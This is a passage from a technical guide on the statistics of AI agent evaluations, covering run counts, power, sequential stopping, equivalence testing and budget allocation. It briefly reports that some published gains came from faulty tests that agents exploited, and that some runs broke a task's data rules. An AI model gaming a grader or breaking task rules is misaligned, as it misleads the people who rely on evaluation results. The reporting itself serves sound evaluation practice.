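| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a 2-point gain at the median standard deviation takes 9 runs, or 15 if the evaluator wants 95 percent power. The formula assumes that run scores are roughly normal. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this and found a clear departure from normality in only one of the twelve configurations, though ten scores per configuration are too few to reveal a mild one.

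The smallest numbers of runs in the table are too low because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. If the evaluator must estimate $\sigma$ from the runs, a t-test will detect a 5-point gain only about 45 percent of the time with two runs of each agent, and about 86 percent of the time with three. The correction is proportionally smaller for studies with more runs. For example, it raises the number needed to detect a 2-point gain from 9 to 10.

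Readers of a published comparison can use the formula in reverse to find the smallest difference the study could detect. With $n$ runs of each agent and 80 percent power, that difference is $3.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it is 5.9 points with one run, 3.4 with three and 1.9 with ten. So if a paper reports no significant difference after three runs of each agent, the better agent could easily be 2 points ahead.

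Byrne's rule for two conditions gives nearly the same number of runs. Setting each half-width to half the gap gives $n = 4\,(1.96)^2(\sigma/\Delta)^2$, or about $15.4\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$. The evaluator should still test the difference directly instead of checking whether the two intervals overlap. With that many runs, a direct test detects the difference about 79 percent of the time, while the intervals separate only about half the time.

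Some questions concern a difference between differences, for example whether a new model improves one harness more than another. The answer depends on four mean scores, so its variance is twice that of a single difference between two means, and each of the four groups requires about $31.4(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs.

### What 584 runs of one task showed

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are fairly steady because each one is an average across 500 tasks. A team that wants an agent for one particular job doesn't have that advantage. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured the variation on a single machine-learning task.

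The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. It has eight facts about each flight, such as airline, route and departure time. It may edit the program and try up to 40 versions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then score the final version on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148.

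The 584 runs came in three stages. The first stage had 116 runs and covered six harnesses with six models, at about three runs per pairing. The second used three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) and two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash), with 52 runs for each of the six pairings, or 312 in total. The third added 156 runs, 52 for each of the same three harnesses with GLM-5.3, a larger model related to GLM-5.3 Flash. The data, instructions and computing budget stayed the same throughout the second and third stages.

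The agents nearly always improved the program, by about 0.028 on average. Establishing which pairing did best was much harder. In the second stage, after the researchers excluded ten runs that broke the task's data rules, the six pairings' mean scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. This spread of 0.0095 is smaller than the median standard deviation among runs of the same pairing, which was 0.0107.

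Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then asked how often a small study would rank two pairings in the wrong order. They compared every possible set of three runs from one pairing with every possible set of three from another pairing on the same model. The pairing with the lower overall mean scored higher in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, depending on the pairings, compared with the 50 percent error rate of a coin toss.

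The first stage had the same weakness. On four of its six models, the gap between the best and worst harness was about as large as the gap between two runs of one harness. Chance alone would have produced similar gaps if all six harnesses had been equally good.

With the usual approximation of $16\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$, the observed differences lead to these run counts:

| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Runs of each |
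|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

These figures are probably too low for planning a new study, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the data, and the widest of several gaps is usually wide partly by luck. Even 52 runs left the order on GLM-5.3 Flash in doubt. OpenCode led pi there by about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence when the gap is the widest of three.

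The larger model's advantage was clear by comparison, at about seven standard errors, but it was smaller than one standard deviation of a single run. With only one run of each model, the smaller model would have won 28 percent of the time.

The best harness also depended on the model. OpenCode had the highest mean on GLM-5.3 Flash, and pi had the highest on the other two models. Changing from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 raised pi's mean by 0.0152 but OpenCode's by only 0.0055. The difference between these gains is 0.0097, or 3.3 standard errors. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had not planned this comparison, so they treat the result as a pattern to test in a new study.

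A few runs are much more useful to a team that only wants one good program. If the team makes three attempts, discards any that break the rules and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of flights, the median AUC is 0.0081 higher than with a single attempt. With ten attempts, it is 0.0136 higher. The team only needs to know which finished program is best, not which pairing is better on average, and it can compare the programs precisely by testing them on many flights.

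All these numbers come from one task, and another task could have a very different ratio of noise to differences. The models also ran on hosted services that may have changed between runs. But the scores did not drift within the last stage, where the first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places.

### When each run produces a new agent

A run can include more than a new attempt at the tasks. Some methods improve an agent automatically by rewriting its instructions, its stored notes or its harness, testing the changes and keeping those that score higher. If someone repeats the whole process, it produces a different agent. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separated this variation, with variance $\tau^2$, from the variance $\sigma^2$ that appears when the same finished agent takes the test again. To compare two such methods, an evaluator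 needs

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

complete runs of each, and every run has to repeat the improvement process from the start. Testing one finished agent many times reduces only the $\sigma^2$ part, as with the models trained from different seeds.

Zeng and colleagues made 1,030 independent runs of seven such methods. They also collected 171 published results, in which the proposed method beat its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of these results included a variance estimate, and only 6 averaged over more than one run of the improvement process. Detecting a true difference of 3.4 points would take about 5 runs of each method on SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks), 10 on OfficeQA (questions about documents), 19 on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and 23 on Terminal-Bench. A quarter of the published leads were 1.2 points or less, and detecting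 a 1.2-point difference on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs of each method.

Researchers usually run each method once. Zeng and colleagues calculated that comparing four methods this way would identify the best one 51 to 73 percent of the time on the first three benchmarks and 33 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench. A random guess would be right 25 percent of the time.

Some published gains were so large that one run was enough to detect them, but many of these came from faults in the test. For example, a method might teach the agent the only answer format that the grader accepts. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the faulty evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

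### Waiting for the average to settle

Simulation researchers have argued for years about how many runs are enough. *Determining the Number of Simulation Runs* (Ritter, Schoelles and colleagues, 2011) reviews 33 papers from a 2004 conference on models of human thinking. More than a third didn't give the number of runs, and the only reasons given for choosing a number were to match the number of human subjects or to achieve "stable performance".

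Ritter and colleagues regard a simulation as a theory that makes a definite prediction, so they think modellers should run it until that prediction is clear, rather than treat its runs as a small sample of behaviour, like data from an experiment. They recommend continuing until the results are stable enough for the size of effect that matters. When runs are expensive, they recommend using power calculations to set a minimum number. Byrne agrees that modellers need a better rule, but he objects that these power calculations assume there are only two conditions and don't apply to proportions, so he prefers to use confidence intervals.

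Many modellers use a simpler version of stability and stop when another run hardly changes the average. This is weak evidence, because each new run has less influence on the average than the one before. If $\bar x_n$ is the average of the first $n$ scores, adding the next score $x_{n+1}$ changes it by

$$\bar x_{n+1}-\bar x_n = \frac{x_{n+1}-\bar x_n}{n+1}$$

After $n$ runs, one more run typically changes the average score by about $\sigma/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The standard error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 26th run typically moves the average by 0.06 points, while the average may easily be wrong by 0.3. An evaluator who stops when the average barely moves can also stop far too early by luck, since the average doesn't move at all if the third score happens to equal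 the average of the first two.

*When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) proposes a more formal version, the Ω test. After at least 30 runs, the modeller divides the variance of the results by their mean and multiplies by 100, then repeats the calculation after every further run. The modeller stops when this value changes by less than a fixed threshold, Ω, for a set number of runs in a row. If the simulation has several outputs, all must pass.

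Requiring several small changes in a row gives some protection against luck, but it doesn't fix the main weakness, which is that the changes shrink as runs accumulate whether or not the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. The measure also depends on the units, so the same Ω would stop the study at different points depending on whether scores are recorded as percentages or fractions. For an agent with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the value is 4.5 with percentages and 0.045 with fractions.

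Checking whether the average is stable is still useful for detecting drift. If the second half of a long series averages clearly higher or lower than the first, the provider may have changed the model, and more runs won't give a meaningful average. The evaluator should use the standard error to decide when to stop, instead of the last change in the average.

### Fixing the smallest difference that matters

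Lofgren and colleagues proposed the Ω test because they think significance tests are unsuitable for simulations. Two settings of a model almost always produce slightly different results, so a modeller who can make unlimited runs can make any difference statistically significant. A significant result therefore shows mainly that the modeller made many runs.

If an evaluator could run two agents 10,000 times each, and each agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.02 points. A true gap of 0.1 points would be nearly five standard errors, but few customers would choose an agent because of it.

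Agent evaluators usually have the opposite problem, because they can afford too few runs, but the remedy is the same. Before the first run, the evaluator sets $\Delta$ in the formula to the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, a company might decide that an agent that costs 20 percent more is worth buying only if its success rate is at least 2 percentage points higher. At the median standard deviation, the company then needs 9 or 10 runs of each agent, rather than the 36 needed to detect a 1-point gain. The evaluator should also report the interval for the difference, so that readers can apply their own thresholds.

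Lofgren and colleagues cite *How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?* (Seri and Secchi, 2017) for the proposal that modellers report the statistical power their number of runs provides. They object that this leaves too many choices open, and they want a universal threshold, as arbitrary as the 5 percent significance level but equally easy to apply. But the main open choice is which difference matters. That depends on what the result is for, so a universal threshold would only hide the choice.

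### Stopping early without raising false positives

Checking the results of an expensive evaluation along the way and stopping as soon as the difference is significant can save money, but it increases the risk of declaring a difference between equally good agents. The gap between their average scores grows and shrinks by chance as the runs accumulate, and each check gives it another opportunity to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Stopping at that moment leaves out later runs that might have shrunk the gap again.

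Testing repeatedly as runs accumulate, and stopping once the difference is significant, raises the false-positive rate. The rate is 5 percent with one planned test, about 8 percent if the evaluator tests after half of the runs and again at the end, about 14 percent with five equally spaced tests, and about 19 percent with ten. If the evaluator keeps testing with no limit on the number of runs, even equally good agents will eventually show a significant difference. Someone who makes three runs, finds a promising but non-significant lead and then makes three more is already testing twice. Stopping when the lead happens to be large also exaggerates the size of the difference.

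Statisticians who design medical trials correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The simplest method, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by the number of looks, so each of five tests uses the 1 percent level. This is stricter than necessary, because successive looks share most of their data. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look but calculates it so that the total false-positive rate is exactly 5 percent. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it later. For a study of 40 runs of each agent with five looks, the difference must exceed these numbers of standard errors:

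| Runs of each agent so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 16 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 24 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 32 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| False positives overall | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's method is more likely to end the study early if the difference is large. The O'Brien–Fleming method almost never ends it at the first look, but its final threshold is close to that of a single test. For a 1-point difference and a standard deviation of 1.5, a study with a single test needs 36 runs of each agent. With five looks, the maximum rises to about 37 under O'Brien–Fleming and 44 under Pocock, but the evaluator will often finish sooner. The thresholds assume a well-measured standard deviation. If the evaluator has only a handful of run scores to estimate it from, the early thresholds need to be higher.

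Both methods require the evaluator to fix the number of looks at the results in advance. An evaluator who wants to look after every run, without deciding in advance when to stop, can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each run such that all the intervals contain the true difference with 95 percent probability. The evaluator can stop whenever an interval excludes zero, but each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval from the same number of runs.

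The number of comparisons matters as well as the number of looks. Zeng and colleagues followed 16 runs of two methods that repeatedly test changes to an agent and keep those that score higher. Because the methods kept lucky scores in each round, their own records showed scores on the validation tasks rising by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the same agents with eight attempts per task, the real changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2 points.

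Stopping for precision is much safer, because the decision to stop depends on the width of the interval and not on which system is ahead. A small bias remains because a few scores that happen to agree can end the study too soon, so the plan should include a minimum number of runs. Another safe approach is to use a pilot only to estimate the standard deviation and then fix the total number of runs. Because a small pilot can badly underestimate the noise, Knopov and Shvai recommend putting an upper confidence limit for the variance into the formula instead of the estimate. In their simulations, this greatly reduced the number of studies that were too small.

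### Showing that two systems perform equally well

A developer can't establish that a cheaper agent is as good as an expensive one by finding no significant difference between them, because a study with very few runs will rarely detect a difference of any size. Byrne makes the same point about modellers who use a non-significant result to claim that their simulation matches human behaviour, noting that they are more likely to get this result if they make fewer runs.

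Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the agents are equivalent. The evaluator chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and assumes that the agents differ by at least $\delta$ unless the data show otherwise. The standard procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), tests whether the new agent is less than $\delta$ worse and whether it is less than $\delta$ better. If both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, the evaluator concludes that the agents are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

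Suppose the margin is 2 points. An interval from −0.4 to 1.6 establishes equivalence. An interval from −1 to 3 is inconclusive, since the agents may be equal or may differ by more than the margin. An interval from 0.5 to 1.5 shows that one agent is better, but by too little to matter. This addresses the complaint that enough runs make any difference statistically significant.

If the two agents are truly equal, Knopov and Shvai's formula for 80 percent power is

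$$n = 2\,(1.645+1.282)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 17.1\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, showing that two equally good agents are equivalent within 2 points takes about 10 runs of each, and showing it within 1 point takes about 39. If one agent is really 1 point better, the number needed for the 2-point margin rises from about 10 to about 28. Knopov and Shvai found the formula unreliable for fewer than five runs, so they advise making at least five even when it gives a lower number.

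Knopov and Shvai developed the method after one of Knopov's studies was inconclusive. The study compared two ways of training an image classifier that can also recognise unfamiliar kinds of image. Each method had two runs, and the mean scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test was far from succeeding. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that with two runs of each method and that much variation, the test would have succeeded only about 3 percent of the time even if the methods were identical. The study would have needed about 12 runs of each method, but this number is very uncertain because it relies on a variance estimated from two runs of each. Its 95 percent interval is 4 to 3,542.

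Knopov had also chosen the margin while analysing the results. Knopov and Shvai therefore present the case as an illustration and say that a new study should fix the margin before collecting data. Someone who sees the interval first can always pick a margin just wide enough to contain it.

Often only one direction matters. For example, a company replacing an expensive agent with a cheap one may only need to know that the cheap one is not much worse. It then needs only one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. If the agents are equally good, this takes about $12.4(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs of each, or 7 runs of each for a margin of 2 points.

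## Dividing a limited budget among tasks, repeats and models

The run counts in the previous section apply when the evaluator repeats whole runs on a fixed set of tasks. The evaluator could instead spend the same money on new tasks, extra attempts at only some tasks, or more runs of the systems that are hardest to tell apart. The best division depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support and on what each option costs.

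### More tasks or more attempts per task

Suppose the claim is about all tasks of a certain kind, and the evaluator can still add tasks. Let $f$ be the fixed cost of a task, which covers writing it, preparing a reference solution and having experts check it. Let $a$ be the cost of one attempt. With $N$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each, the total cost is $C = N(f+Ka)$. Substituting this into the earlier variance formula, $(B+W/K)/N$, gives

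$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{(B+W/K)(f+Ka)}{C} = \frac{Bf + Wa + BaK + Wf/K}{C}$$

Only the last two terms depend on $K$. The term $BaK$ grows with more attempts, because they use up money for new tasks, and $Wf/K$ shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{f}{a}}$$

In the running example, $W$ is 0.10 and $B$ is 0.15. If building a task costs as much as 20 attempts, $K^*$ is $\sqrt{0.67\times 20}$, or about 4. The table shows the result for a budget equal to the cost of 12,000 attempts.

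| Attempts per task | Tasks | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 545 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 500 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 400 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 300 | 2.27 |

The standard error changes little between 2 and 10 attempts, so rough estimates of the variances and costs are good enough.

If a task costs nothing extra, as when a benchmark already has more tasks than the evaluator can afford to run, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one attempt per task. With 1,000 attempts, trying 1,000 tasks once each gives a standard error of 1.58 points, while trying 100 tasks ten times each gives 4.0 points. The best number of attempts per task also falls to about one if ten systems will take the test, because each system's share of the cost of building a task is then equal to the cost of only two attempts. The evaluator should still repeat a small random sample of tasks to measure the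 run-to-run variation.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The paper compares three strategies: asking each question three times, asking as many questions as possible once, and following a plan based on a 30-question pilot. Under the plan, model calls went first to the other 170 questions and then to new wordings of the prompt. Asking each question once stopped reducing the error when the questions ran out.

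### When the set of tasks is fixed

If the claim covers only the tasks in an existing benchmark, variance between tasks adds to the standard error only while some tasks are untried. In the running example of 500 tasks, one attempt at each gives a standard error of 1.41 points. Using the same 500 attempts to try 100 randomly chosen tasks five times each gives 3.74 points, because the other 400 tasks are untried. The evaluator should therefore attempt every task once before repeating any. After that, the standard error comes only from variance within tasks, and each further run reduces it.

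Often the tasks are fixed but the claim is about all tasks of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends raising $K$ in this case until $W/K$ is much smaller than $B$. In its example, where success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four attempts per task cut the variance by half compared with one attempt, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

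All these formulas assume that the score is a plain average. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated two models that rate how offensive or toxic texts are, using distributions fitted to real human ratings. One measure was the distance between a model's average rating of a text and the human average. For the same total number of ratings, this measure separated the models better with fewer texts and more ratings of each, in some settings up to 100 per text. Noise in a text's average rating tends to increase the measured distance, and adding more texts does not remove that error. But when they counted the texts on which one model came closer than the other, using more texts worked better. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically. For a fixed number of calls,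 repeats reduce noise that enters a score as a square, but how the calls are divided does not change noise that enters a plain average.

Repeats can also narrow a confidence interval by showing that a system's answers hardly vary. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use disagreements between repeated answers to put an upper limit on the error. They tested 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 answers each. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of the 16, with a median reduction in width of 30.6 percent. The gain depends on answers rarely changing, which is less likely with agents.

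### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Two agents tested on the same tasks face the same hard and easy ones, so much of the variation between tasks cancels when the evaluator subtracts their results task by task. With $K$ attempts by each agent at each of $N$ tasks, the variance of the difference between their mean scores is

$$\frac{B_D + (W_A+W_B)/K}{N}, \qquad B_D = B_A + B_B - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,p_B)$$

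where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the agents' chances of success on a task. Suppose a second agent has the same variances as the one in the running example, and the two agents' chances have a correlation of 0.9. Then $B_D$ is only 0.03, compared with 0.30 if each agent had its own random set of tasks. The table gives the standard error of the difference in points, for 500 tasks per agent.

| Method | 1 attempt per task | 10 attempts per task |
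|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of tasks | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| Same tasks, paired | 2.14 | 1.00 |

Pairing removes most of the variation between tasks but leaves the variation between attempts, which repeats reduce, so the best number of attempts per task rises. If a new task costs as much as 20 attempts and both agents use it, the cost formula now gives about 8 attempts per agent on each task.

Pairing lets the evaluator extend the comparison to similar tasks with much less added uncertainty. For a claim about only these 500 tasks, the variance is $(W_A+W_B)/(KN)$ with or without pairing, so the run counts in the previous section still apply.

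Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that frontier models' scores on individual questions typically have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. If both models' scores vary equally, pairing them by question cuts the variance of the difference by 30 to 70 percent. This only requires keeping each model's result on every task, since the paired variance can't be calculated from two published totals.

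### Wang's measurements of paired noise

Wang measured how much pairing and averaging help in practice. He analysed every pair of models on each benchmark, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Where models had answered each question several times, he split the variance of the difference between their scores into within-task and between-task parts, which he calls prediction noise and data noise. For MATH500 he had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had only one answer per question from each model, so he could measure only the total variance.

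His example is HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. The last column shows the smallest observed difference that is significant at the 5 percent level.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
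| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

For 80 percent power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large as these thresholds.

Wang found that in paired comparisons, the noise from repeated answers (prediction noise) is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions (data noise). On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth when two training runs from the same starting model were compared on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging the results of five successive checkpoints in that experiment raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Questions were the main source of variation in the MMLU result, which is consistent with Wang's finding because the MMLU result concerns single scores, and pairing removes most of the variation between questions.

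The total noise for one answer per question was also predictable. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions, the standard error of a paired difference from a similar model was close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Readers can apply this to published results that give only total scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, two agents that score near 50 percent with one attempt per task would need to differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

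Wang notes that the pattern is weaker on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, and that low temperatures can make data noise the larger part, as on CRUXEval. Some Llama models served with vLLM repeated themselves more than expected, and he thinks faulty settings were probably the cause. He used only tests with answers marked right or wrong, and he did not adjust for related questions, such as several about the same passage. Miller found that adjusting for such groups of questions tripled the standard error of a single model's score on DROP, a reading test.

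The model with the higher average can also be the worse one when pass@k matters more than pass@1. In one of Wang's hypothetical cases, model A has a 10 percent chance of solving each question, and model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B's average is five times as high, but with enough attempts A will solve every question and B will still solve only half.

### Giving both systems the same luck

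Simulation modellers extend pairing to random events. For example, they compare two timetables for a bus route by simulating both with the same random sequence of passengers and traffic jams. This method, called common random numbers, leaves the expected difference unchanged. It reduces the variance of the difference if events that help or hurt one timetable tend to do the same to the other.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. One way to sample a token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and pick the highest total. If two models use the same random numbers, they will choose the same token whenever their probabilities agree. Across three benchmarks of questions and short programs, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent.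 The reduction should be greatest for closely related models, such as two fine-tuned versions of one model.

The method requires control of the sampler and, in its basic form, models that share a token vocabulary. Its proofs cover single-token answers. In a long agent attempt, the models' texts soon diverge and the same random numbers then apply to different choices, so the saving will probably be smaller. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that when judges compare answers in pairs to rank more than two models, shared and independent randomness can produce different rankings, even with unlimited samples.

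An evaluator who cannot set a hosted model's seed can still test two agents under much the same conditions. Both agents can start from the same container image, receive the same stored search results and face a simulated customer with the same character and goal. The same version of the grader can mark both without seeing their names. The two agents' attempts can alternate throughout the day, so a slow server affects both about equally. Anything random that the agents share should change from one repeat to the next. If the simulated customer is the same in every repeat, the comparison applies only to that customer.

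### Spending repeats where results are uncertain

Repeating a task that an agent always solves adds almost no information. If the task set is fixed, the best number of attempts at each task is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its outcomes, a rule known as Neyman allocation:

$$m_i = M\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

In the running example, only 200 of the 500 tasks give results that vary between attempts. Spreading a total of $M = 5{,}000$ attempts equally over all 500 tasks gives a standard error of 0.45 points, while making them all on those 200 would give 0.28. The evaluator does not know in advance which tasks vary, so *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes making a few attempts at every task to estimate $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of its results, and then dividing the remaining attempts unevenly.

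Using a small first stage to decide which tasks to repeat can bias the score. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of success on each of many tasks, and the evaluator makes two attempts at each, then eight more only where those two disagree. Most tasks fail both attempts and keep a score of zero, while the extra attempts usually lower the scores of tasks that succeeded once. Averaging all attempts at each task, and then across tasks, gives about 4 percent instead of 10. It is safer to give every task some new attempts in the second stage and calculate the score from those alone.

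*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that determines after each batch where more attempts are needed. It uses a statistical model of all the tasks together and samples more cautiously when success rates are near zero. In a planned evaluation of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, it cut 57 to 97 percent of the attempts across nine test settings, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation. The skipped attempts would still have been useful for studying individual tasks.

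Some systems also need less testing than others. Hugging Face describes a procedure for question-and-answer benchmarks, Flash-HELM, which tests all models lightly and only the best ones thoroughly. With eight agents, running each ten times would take 80 runs, whereas running each twice and then the best three eight more times would take 40. The evaluator gives up a precise ranking of the other five and takes a small risk of eliminating the best agent after two unlucky runs.

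Simulation researchers have a formula for this, called optimal computing budget allocation. *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation* (2024) traces it to work by Chen in 1995 and later papers by Chen and colleagues. Its aim is to maximise the chance of picking the best system. Let $b$ be the system with the highest mean score, $\delta_i$ the gap between its mean and that of system $i$, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of one run of system $i$. The numbers of runs should satisfy

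$$\frac{n_i}{n_j} = \left(\frac{\sigma_i/\delta_i}{\sigma_j/\delta_j}\right)^2 \ \text{for } i,j\neq b, \qquad n_b = \sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq b}\frac{n_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Systems with noisier scores get more runs, as do those that score close to the leader. The leader also gets many, because every comparison involves it. If nine equally noisy rivals were equally close to the leader, it would get three times as many runs as each of them.

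Suppose three agents have the scores below, a standard deviation of 1.5 points each, and a total of 30 runs.

| Agent | Mean score | Gap to the leader | Equal division | Chen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | – | 10 | 14 |
| B | 50 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| C | 48 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

Agent B's gap is a third of C's, so Chen's rule gives B nine times as many runs as C before rounding. If these means are the true means, equal division picks the wrong agent about 7 percent of the time and Chen's rule about 4 percent. Equal division would need 42 runs to match that lower error rate.

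In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the gaps and standard deviations from early runs. *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) proves that bad luck in these runs can make the rule select the wrong system. Suppose the first three runs put A at 49, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 because their scores happened to be close, while the estimates for B and C are correct. B now appears to lead. The rule gives A less than 1 percent of the runs, so the evaluator may never discover the mistake. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using one pooled standard deviation for all the agents and setting a minimum number of runs for each.

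The formula is also an approximation. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (2022) explains that the derivation assumes the leader gets far more runs than any rival, which is untrue in this example. The formula's guarantees are for very large budgets, and *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) proposes a version that adjusts to smaller ones. An evaluator with money for only ten or twenty runs may do just as well by dropping the clear losers and dividing the remaining runs equally among the others.

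### Running only tasks of middling difficulty

Tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to rank agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts solved. On the benchmarks where the method worked, this removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, in line with the 2- to 3.5-fold saving Hugging Face reports.

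The running example shows why this can work. Suppose a second agent scores 2 points higher, all from the 200 tasks with uncertain outcomes. On all 500 tasks, the gap is 2 points and the standard deviation of a run is 1.4 points. On the 200 uncertain tasks alone, the gap is 5 points and the standard deviation is 3.5. The ratio of the gap to the noise is the same, so the evaluator still needs repeats, but each one takes only 40 percent of the attempts.

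Ndzomga chose the tasks using one group of agents and tested the choice on others. Across eight benchmarks, rankings from the better reduced sets had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full rankings. In the hardest test, which used harnesses not involved in the selection, about one pair of agents in ten was ranked in the wrong order. If those pairs mostly had similar scores, they are the ones an evaluator most wants to separate. The reduced sets were much worse at predicting full scores than rankings. The share of variance their predictions explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65 with new harnesses, and on one web-browsing benchmark the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

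The filter therefore does not preserve the absolute score. It can also miss a new agent's success on tasks that all earlier agents failed, or a new failure on easy tasks. Ndzomga recommends full runs when a benchmark is new, when capabilities jump, and periodically as a check. The method also needs enough suitable tasks, and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four.

### Borrowing a noise estimate

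An evaluator who tests many versions of one agent can run the original repeatedly to measure how much its results vary, and assume that the other versions vary equally. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, which tested three ways of making coding agents cheaper. Four agents and two benchmarks gave them 8 baselines and 24 modified versions. Running everything three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500. Instead, they ran the baselines and nine of the modified versions three times each and the other 15 once, or 66 runs in total.

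Hu and colleagues could check the assumption against the nine versions they repeated. In eight of them, the standard deviation of the cost was between 0.28 and 1.38 times the baseline's. In the ninth, which gave the agent a tool for searching code, it was 2.39 times the baseline's, and they used that larger value for this version. They also checked that their findings about cost from single runs would hold if the borrowed estimates were 1.5 times larger.

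With three runs per estimate, the check could easily miss a moderate increase in noise. One version in nine exceeded the 1.5 margin, so one or two of the 15 unrepeated versions might too. Hu and colleagues also treated each baseline's standard deviation as exact. They counted a single run as showing a real effect if it differed from the baseline mean by at least 1.9 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were exact, a change with no effect would cross this threshold in a given direction 5 percent of the time. With a standard deviation estimated from three runs, it does so about 12 percent of the time. Their largest savings, up to 42 percent of an agent's cost, are far above any of these thresholds, but small changes in success rate are much less certain.

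### Reusing other evaluators' attempts

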